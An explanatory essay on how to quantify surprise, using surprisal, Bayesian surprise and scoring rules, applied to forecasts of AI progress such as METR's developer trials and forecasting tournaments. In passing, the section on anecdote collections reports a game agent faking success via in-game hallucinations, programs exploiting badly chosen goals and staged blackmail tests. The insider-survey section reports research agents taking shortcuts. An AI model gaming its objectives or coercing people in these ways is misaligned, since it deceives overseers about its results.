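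The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. The trend for the best models, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, rises by 14 points a year and reaches 168 in mid-November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174. That was six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Epoch AI had also calculated a range with a 90% chance of containing the next leading model's score. In mid-November the range was 164.5 to 174.1, so 174 was near the top but still inside it. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point", and Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average.

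The choice of trend line matters even more. Epoch AI fits a slower trend, about 6 points a year, to models that were not trained to reason step by step before answering. Extended to November 2026, that line reaches about 146, so the same score would be more than four years ahead of it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI chose between curves by checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

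A lead of a few months can also be smaller than it sounds. In CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, the "expectations" are the values predicted by a curve from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can reliably complete. The curve doubles every seven months, and several models reached its predicted values one to three months early. That means they could complete tasks roughly 10% to 35% longer than the curve predicted for that date.

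A trend can also predict a new record, which is then novel but not surprising. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) illustrates the difference with a game in which a player guesses the next card. If every card so far has been different, another unseen card is novel but expected, while a repeat would be surprising.

### Twenty tosses of a coin

Twenty tosses of a coin can produce 1,048,576 different sequences. If the coin is fair, each is equally likely, so whichever one occurs has a surprisal of 20 bits, far more than A's 8.1. Yet 20 heads in a row would astonish almost everyone, while a particular jumble of heads and tails, though exactly as improbable, would surprise nobody.

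In 1982, the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that an improbable event is surprising only if it also casts substantial doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable. This happens when an alternative to those assumptions, unlikely at first but not absurd, would have made the event highly probable. Baras quotes and criticizes this account in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*

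Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the coin has two heads. After 20 heads, that probability rises to 99.9%, and the Bayesian surprise is 9.9 bits. After a jumble of heads and tails, it falls to zero, and the Bayesian surprise is about 0.001 bits. Surprisal ranks the two outcomes the wrong way round. It stays at 20 bits for the jumble but is only about 10 bits for the 20 heads, because the possibility of a two-headed coin made them more probable.

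Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that a surprising observation undermines the observer's existing model and suggests a different cause, a view close to Horwich's.

It is difficult to decide which alternatives count. A weighted die would explain ten fives in a row, but Baras points out that it would not explain 3535353535, which seems just as much in need of an explanation. A magician who likes that pattern would explain it, but a magician who likes 1642346124 would explain that sequence equally well, so every result would be surprising if such magicians counted. Horwich therefore admits only alternatives whose initial probability is not negligible. Bayesian arithmetic has the same effect. Baras imagines a demon who is fond of one sequence of 12 rolls and whose existence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If that sequence occurs, the demon becomes about two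 billion times more probable but is still too improbable to be worth considering.

Baras objects that, with this restriction, ordinary Bayesian reasoning is sufficient and the idea of a "striking" event adds nothing. That is a serious problem for philosophers who want to argue from striking facts to the existence of God or of many universes, but not for someone who only wants to measure how far a benchmark score should change their mind.

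Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, agrees that improbability is not enough but rejects Horwich's definition. According to Baras, both Harker and George Schlesinger object that ruling out the alternatives does not remove the surprise. If people proved that a die was fair and then rolled ten fives in a row, they would probably be more surprised than ever. Baras replies that they would *feel* surprised but would have no reason to look for an explanation other than chance. An engineer who finds no leaked answers or scoring errors behind a startling score could be in the same position, although ruling out every alternative is much harder for a language model than for a die.

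Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that surprise as an emotion also depends on what matters to the observer. Their example is the Robinsons, a Tennessee couple who won the lottery at odds of 292 million to one, or 28 bits. The couple's win would rightly surprise their friends, but strangers knew that somebody was likely to win and had no reason to care that it was the Robinsons.

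They also deny that a surprising fact has to be improbable, and give an example from arithmetic. Adding 0.01, 0.001, 0.0002, 0.00003, 0.000005 and so on, with the digits taken from the Fibonacci series (in which every number is the sum of the previous two), gives exactly 1/89. Standard probability theory assigns this fact a probability of 1, so its surprisal is zero. Turing's surprises at his machines were similar, because the results followed from what he already knew. For people who haven't done the calculation, surprisal is useful only if it is based on the probabilities they actually held.

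Another approach to the coin is to group its outcomes. If only the number of heads is recorded, 11 heads has a probability of 16% and a surprisal of 2.6 bits, while 20 heads still has 20 bits. This matches intuition, but only because whoever chose the grouping already knew that coins can be biased. Someone who chooses the grouping after seeing the result can make almost any irregular sequence look rare. The argument over Claude's enzyme system also depended on how broadly the outcome was described.

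### The 2025 critique of the standard measures

In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) want autonomous experimental systems to recognize when something unexpected deserves attention. They object that surprisal measures how rare an event is, even though we may learn nothing from a rare event. In their example, every spot on a dartboard is equally likely to be hit, so each throw lands somewhere improbable but adds no knowledge.

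An existing correction, *residual information surprise*, subtracts the surprisal of the most likely outcome from that of the actual outcome. The dartboard then scores zero, while A's miss scores 3.5 bits and B's 0.2, however finely the benchmark divides its scores. Wang and colleagues object that finding the most likely outcome would require an all-knowing oracle. This objection seems too strong when an observer has stated a forecast, since anyone can find the most likely outcome in it. The more serious problem is that 20 heads also score zero if the observer is sure the coin is fair.

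Wang and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise becomes "stubborn", because the more data observers have, the less any new observation changes their beliefs. Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. They reason that one such particle would hardly change physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes in general, so its Bayesian surprise would be small. But this depends on which beliefs one includes. A physicist who had given even a small probability to an unknown kind of particle could have revised that probability a great deal, as the observer did with the two-headed coin.

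*Confidence-corrected surprise* is one attempt to overcome the stubbornness. It compares the observer's current beliefs with the beliefs that a newcomer with no initial preference between the hypotheses would form from the new observation alone. In C's case, the newcomer would end up 86% confident in fast progress, and the measure gives 2.1 bits instead of 0.45. Wang and colleagues point out that somebody still has to choose the newcomer's starting beliefs, which is difficult and subjective.

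They also criticize both families of measures for judging observations one at a time and for registering surprise in only one direction. Their replacement uses *mutual information*, which is how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output. Mutual information surprise is the change in its estimated value, *Î*, when *m* new observations join the first *n*:

> MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

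They derive upper and lower limits for this change, assuming that the true mutual information has stayed the same. A result above the upper limit suggests that the machine has suddenly learned more about how inputs and outputs are related, and one below the lower limit suggests that learning has stalled or that the data have become noisier.

Wang and colleagues first tested this on a rule that returns the last digit of a number, starting with 100 examples. The measure fell below its lower limit when they then supplied the same example 100 times, and also when they replaced the outputs with random digits. It rose above its upper limit when they introduced a region with entirely new outputs. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise, calculated for one observation at a time, drifted downward when the same example was repeated, but showed no consistent pattern in the other two cases.

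In a second test, simulated sensors mapped pollution that kept changing. Adjusting the sampling according to mutual information surprise reduced the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. A rival rule, which discarded old data whenever the running total of surprisal passed a fixed threshold, did worse than making no adjustment. But it was not a strong rival, because a running total of surprisal normally grows even when the forecasts are perfect, as the coin tosses illustrate. A low fixed threshold will therefore trigger the rule repeatedly.

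The new measure is designed for a machine that collects a long series of inputs and outputs. It doesn't use a stated forecast, so it can't be used to judge whether A should have been surprised by a score of 62. The older measures remain more useful for most claims about unexpected AI behavior, which concern a single event. Wang and colleagues' method never reacts to one new observation alone, because without further checks nobody can know whether it is informative or a mistake. That reasoning also applies to claims about single events.

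### A hundred tests at once

Companies often test a new model on many benchmarks. Suppose a perfectly calibrated observer forecasts 100 scores and calls a result surprising if it falls in a range they gave only a 5% chance. On average, five results will be surprising even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts. If the results are independent, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one surprise. A journalist who reports only the surprising results will give readers the impression that the model's performance was unexpected.

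A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If a result counted as surprising only when it fell in a range with a probability of 0.05%, the chance of any false alarm among the 100 would be about 5%. Counting the surprises also helps, because a calibrated observer would see ten or more at the 5% threshold only about 3% of the time.

But scores for the same model are rarely independent. If the model is better than expected at reasoning, it will probably beat the forecasts on dozens of benchmarks at once. The long-run average is still five surprises per hundred scores, but the surprises come in bunches. In the extreme case where all the scores rise and fall together, a calibrated observer has a 95% chance of no surprises and a 5% chance of a hundred. So forty surprises from one model may be little more evidence than a single surprise.

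### Bad forecaster or bad luck?

A's miss could mean that A is a poor forecaster, but good forecasters also miss by this much occasionally. Suppose half of all forecasters are calibrated and half are overconfident, with errors typically twice as large as they state. A miss of 2.2 standard deviations is about three times as likely from an overconfident forecaster as from a calibrated one. The probability that A is overconfident therefore rises from 50% to about 75%, which is a reason for suspicion but not conclusive.

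With 25 independent questions, it is easy to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. The squared distances from the forecast should average about 1 for a calibrated forecaster and about 4 for an overconfident one. A calibrated forecaster's average would exceed 1.5 by chance only about 5% of the time, and an overconfident forecaster's average would almost never fall below 1.5.

A forecaster could cheat this test by always stating a huge spread. A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive, because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. One such rule, the logarithmic score, uses surprisal as the penalty. Another, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the average penalty for someone who believes an event is 70% likely, depending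 on what they report.

| Reported probability | Surprisal (bits) | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first two rules are proper, since the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Absolute error isn't proper, because the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. The two proper rules differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. If an event happens that a forecaster gave no chance, their logarithmic penalty becomes infinite and no later forecast can reduce it, whereas the Brier penalty for one question never exceeds 1.

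For yes-or-no questions, adding up surprisal also shows whether a forecaster has been unlucky. Someone who gives 70% to each of 100 independent events should average about 0.88 bits per question. An average of 1.2 bits would mean only 44 of the events had happened. If the forecaster is calibrated, the chance of so few is less than one in a million.

Scoring rules also reward forecasters for being informative. If half of all events in some field happen, a person who always answers 50% is calibrated and averages 1 bit of surprise per question. A person who correctly sorts the same events into those with a 90% chance and those with a 10% chance averages 0.47 bits. The second forecaster will occasionally have a surprise of 3.3 bits, larger than any the first will have, but is still a much better guide to what will happen.

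## Can people report afterwards how surprised they were?

Calculating someone's surprisal requires the probability they gave the outcome before it happened. Usually nobody wrote it down, so the only option is to ask them afterwards, when they already know the outcome. Suppose an engineer thought a new model had a 10% chance of passing a test, and after it passes she remembers having thought 30%. Her surprisal was 3.3 bits, but the figure calculated from her memory is 1.7 bits.

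### Knowing the answer

People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students read an account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group received only the account. Four other groups also learned the supposed outcome, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes.

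Students who were told an outcome thought it more probable, whether or not the report was true and however unlikely the outcome was. Being told also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome what they would have said if they hadn't known it, and what other people who didn't know it had said. They overestimated both what they would have known and what the others had known. An engineer who wrongly says "I saw that coming" makes the first mistake, and a commentator who says a lab should have seen it coming may be making the second.

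In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended this to scientific results. Their participants read about experiments that could turn out in either of two ways. Some learned the result of the first trial and estimated how likely further trials were to repeat it. Others made the same estimate for each possible result, supposing it had occurred. Those who believed they knew the actual result were more confident that it would happen again. In AI research, such overconfidence could lead a team to skip a repeat run that would have shown that the result came from a lucky random seed.

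Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias by making people think about how a study could have turned out differently. Warning people about the bias has little effect.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found the bias again. The other two failed, and the conclusion of one, from 2025, was that the original experiment does not replicate well. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the case for it doesn't depend on the 1975 study. But the failed replications are a reason not to assume that the bias is large in any particular engineer's memory.

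### Collections of surprises

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* relies on this kind of memory. It defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations based on intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. It mentions hindsight bias as a problem for readers, who may find a result obvious once somebody has explained it, but maintains that experimenters are generally "well-situated to objectively report on their subjective experience of surprise".

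Fischhoff's results count against relying on experimenters' later reports of surprise, since experimenters know the outcome too. However, hindsight bias should make them understate their surprise, so those who still remember being astonished do so despite the bias. The appeal of a good story could make them overstate it, and in this case so could the reward of coauthorship, which went to everyone behind a selected anecdote. The best evidence is something the experimenter did at the time. For example, someone who spent a week looking for a bug that wasn't there probably did not expect the result.

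A successor, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. The rest come from papers, interviews and other public accounts. In one, a program proposed quantum optics experiments that seemed impossible. In another, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success.

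The most famous anecdote is Move 37, from the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a way that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalled in a 2020 interview that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. That suspicion is better evidence of surprise than any adjective they could have used for the move, because people who suspect an operator's error can't have thought the move likely.

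But Silver was speaking four years after the match, and the collection's other witness, Marc Lanctot, who watched from London, wrote his account for the collection up to a decade after it. Silver also said in the interview that it "should come as no surprise" when such systems discover things unknown to humans. His two remarks are compatible, since AlphaGo could have been likely to play some unfamiliar move but very unlikely to play this one. Hindsight bias could also have produced the second remark, and only a prediction from before the match could settle which explanation is right.

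Collections like these show that AI systems in many subfields surprise their builders, and they often explain how it happened, but they can't show how frequently it happens. For the 2018 collection, the organizers asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected, so the 90 could have come from 200 experiments or 200,000. Dharna and colleagues also leave out most staged tests of whether a model will resort to things like blackmail. They conclude that unexpected behavior is "commonplace in modern AI". That may well be true, but establishing it would take something like drawing a random sample of experiments and asking every team the same question.

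The anecdotes also don't show who else would have been surprised. A colleague may have expected the result. Anyone who had read the 2018 stories about programs exploiting badly chosen goals had less reason to be surprised when later programs did the same.

### Asking before the result

The obvious remedy is to ask people for predictions before they see the result. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Science* that researchers should do this routinely. With the predictions on record, readers can't as easily claim they knew the answer all along. A study that finds no effect also becomes more interesting if experts had predicted a large one, which gives journals a reason to publish it. Forecasts can also help researchers choose which ideas to test when they can test only a few.

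A trial by the research organization METR shows what such predictions can add. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Before learning the choice, the programmer estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. Economists and machine-learning experts also predicted the trial's overall result from a detailed description of it.

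| Who estimated | When | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | Without knowing the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Without knowing the result | −38% |
| 16 developers | Before the tasks | −24% |
| The same developers | After the study | −20% |
| *Measured result* | | *+19%* |

AI made the developers slower, although all three groups had predicted it would make them faster. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be small, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the forecasts were wrong about the direction. When Becker and colleagues call their result surprising, readers can therefore check whom it surprised and by how much.

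The developers' later estimate shows a problem separate from hindsight bias. They had expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%. If asked whether AI had performed as they expected, most would presumably have said yes. That answer would have been wrong even if they remembered their forecast perfectly, because they were mistaken about the outcome. The mistake is easy to make, since each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and could not compare the two. A report of surprise is therefore reliable only if the person knows both what they expected and what happened.

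The developers were wrong about the average effect of AI, but they were good at ranking tasks. Tasks they expected to take longer generally did, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

The expert forecasts also have weaknesses. Becker and colleagues paid experts for accuracy, but one who predicted a 38% saving would still have earned about $20 of a possible $50, and one who predicted no effect would have earned about $49. The payment also never fell below zero, so the formula was not a proper scoring rule, as the researchers acknowledge. More importantly, the published forecasts are single numbers with no spread, so nobody can calculate the surprisal from them. The economists' average was 58 percentage points from the result, which would be a miss of almost four standard deviations for someone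 with a standard deviation of 15 points, but only about one and a half for someone with a standard deviation of 40.

The trial also covered a narrow setting. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both the developers' experience and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to other programmers or to later AI systems.

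### What METR has found since

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. The interval for returning developers also includes the 24% reduction that the original group had predicted, so a forecast that was wrong in early 2025 may have been about right by the end of the year.

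The researchers consider these figures unreliable, mainly because people's expectations had begun to distort the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks AI was likely to help with most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. METR is now changing the design, and its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments and giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

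METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 as of March 2025 and by 2 as of March 2026. The first trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, while the trial measured time. But METR doubts that the survey answers are accurate. It examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions, and in the two cases where it could inspect public work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain.

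METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, though they may also have overcorrected or done different work. Respondents also made a new forecast, with a median of 2.5 times the value by March 2027. METR wants to question the same people again later, but that would compare their forecast with another self-report.

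METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to read it. Whatever AI now contributes at such a company, the 2025 trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge a tool even after many hours of using it.

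### Twelve insiders

Another set of predictions came from people working on the study they were predicting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

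Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators how likely an agent was to produce a paper that would earn at least a "weak accept". The median answer was 30%, but the range was wide:

| Probability of at least a weak accept | Respondents | Surprisal if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 2 | 0.15 bits or less |
| 20–30% | 5 | 0.3 to 0.5 bits |
| 40–60% | 4 | 0.7 to 1.3 bits |
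| 95% | 1 | 4.3 bits |

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1. Most of the group were not very surprised, but one member had given this outcome a probability of only 5%. If the researchers had asked for opinions only afterwards, they might never have learned of that forecast.

The more detailed questions produced surprises in both directions. Nine of the eleven people who answered expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but the agents debugged their own hardware problems, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical fault. Seven expected the agents to report results selectively, but Kirgis and colleagues found that they tended to abandon attractive claims that further tests didn't support. But ten of twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. The agents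 dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The two rejections alone don't show that the agents did better than expected at the engineering.

One forecast is hard to score. The respondents gave a median probability of 60% that an agent would meet a "moderate" standard, either by answering the question in a novel and defensible way or by impressing the reviewer. The agents did not really answer either question, but the reviewers praised the literature searches and found a few minor results interesting. Whether that meets the standard depends on what "impressing" means, and it would have been better to decide that in advance.

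Eleven of the twelve respondents were coauthors of the study, and the twelfth, Andy Hall, had worked with several of them before. Unlike most outsiders, they knew exactly how the agents would operate, and people who choose to join such a study may not think like other AI researchers. The survey withheld the two research questions, but two respondents, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, had written one of the original papers and helped set up that half of the experiment. They also reviewed the agent's attempt, and Africa wrote the review that gave it a 2.

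This probably made no difference here, because the papers were clearly bad and the reviews are public. But a grader who had predicted failure might grade a borderline paper more harshly. Forecasting tournaments largely avoid this problem by asking much larger groups, most of whose members don't help decide the answer.

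## Who was surprised by AI progress between 2022 and 2026?

The programmers in METR's trial and the twelve insiders each made predictions about a single study. Since 2021, several organizations have asked much larger groups what they expected of AI in general, and many of those forecasts have *resolved*, meaning the outcome is now known. The groups should be compared carefully because they differed in more than expertise. They answered in different years, when different AI models were recent, and some had volunteered because they already followed the subject.

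### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other subjects, and tried to change each other's minds. They finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including four about what AI systems could do. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (exams from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right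 and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the last two columns show these probabilities as surprisal.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Surprisal, superforecasters | Surprisal, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.4 bits | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.8 bits | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
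| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.4 bits | 3.5 bits |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The columns add up to 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. But AI test results tend to rise together, so the superforecasters' joint surprisal is between 5.4 bits, the figure for the Olympiad alone, and 15.

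Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The two groups were about equally accurate across all their short-run questions, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI don't mean they were worse forecasters in general.

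New information also became available partway through. Most participants filed their first forecasts around July 2022 and their final ones around October. In July, the Minerva model raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score would be above 55% in 2024. They had failed to anticipate Minerva, possibly because some ran out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were not as low, and Steinhardt notes that they may have already heard about Minerva. If so, part of the gap between the groups reflects who was following machine-learning research that month.

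The tournament's spending forecasts suggest another cause. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, and experts, including some who worked on other risks, expected 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over two years, growth of 11% a year raises spending by less than a quarter, while growth in Epoch AI's range multiplies it by about 1.8 to 3.6. Someone who expected so little extra spending on computing power had reason to expect slow progress on the benchmarks too.

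Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those. Predicting no change would have failed badly on MATH, where the best score passed 69% within a year of Minerva. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. A result can therefore surprise most of the people asked and still lie close to the extrapolated trend.

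### The same benchmarks, other forecasters

Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had begun commissioning forecasts through the forecasting platform Hypermind in August 2021. Its forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he talked to also expected less progress than there was.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score was 69.6%, a little below his median, and the MMLU score was a little above it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read his reasoning, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had worked out that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. All three had access to the same published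 facts, so they probably differed in what they had noticed or thought through.

Hypermind's platform may have contributed to the surprise. A participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest commented on Steinhardt's post that, as far as they could remember, Hypermind's page displayed current scores, which would lower uninformed forecasters' estimates, and that an earlier version limited how wide a forecast could be. The same commenter had left the tournament's MMLU question alone after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The MMLU result carried 3.8 bits of surprise for the superforecasters but would have carried almost none for this participant.

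*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's comparison to argue that long-range forecasts should be weighted by the track records of the kinds of forecaster who make them. This is reasonable, but Steinhardt acknowledges that his ranking rests on two benchmarks. The tournament also gives little support for using short-run records to weight long-range forecasts, since participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100.

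### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, produced much better forecasts. Around the end of 2024, respondents predicted the best results that AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 of them, most of whom found the survey through the publication's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

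| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
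| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column comes from the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 77% of these ranges contained it. That is close to calibrated, but seven questions are too few to be sure, because respondents tend to miss the same ones.

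The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result. Respondents who answered afterwards overreacted slightly, and their median was about 10% too high. If o3 had come out a month later, the same 421 people would have looked much more surprised by progress in 2025.

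On Cybench, where forecasts were too low, some respondents described how hard the tasks were without working out what the existing trend implied. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores to avoid alarming people about cyberattacks. On SWE-bench, forecasts were too high. Respondents expected companies to optimize for a benchmark they advertise heavily, and noted that scores often climb quickly toward the maximum once they start to rise. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and can't explain why the score stopped at 80.9%.

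The respondents were self-selected, and most expected AI to advance quickly. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark forecasts than the rest, by a margin that chance could easily explain. The respondents' advantages over the 2022 tournament's forecasters were probably that they were looking only a year ahead and that, by then, everyone could see how quickly language models had improved.

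They were worse at predicting AI's implications outside the benchmarks. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did, for a surprisal of 1.7 bits. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping experts invent a new kind of threat or by giving non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to do the first, which seems to have been right. They also didn't expect models to do the second, which turned out to be wrong.

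Specialists had underestimated the same ability. In a study of biological risk that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025, experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but a model had already done so. The experts were wrong about what AI could already do, so running the test could have corrected them without a better theory of AI progress, much as a look at PaLM's training data would have corrected Manyika.

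### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and more regular exercise in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel launched with 339 experts. In its early waves, the superforecasters' answers were usually close to the experts', and where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than either group.

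AI progress soon overtook many of the panel's short-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

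A reader pointed out that the experts' apparent five-year lag rests on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was also about the *best* score, and if ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would reach five is about 39%. The experts probably did expect too little progress, but this result is weaker evidence of that than it seems from the headline.

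The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an even faster case. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

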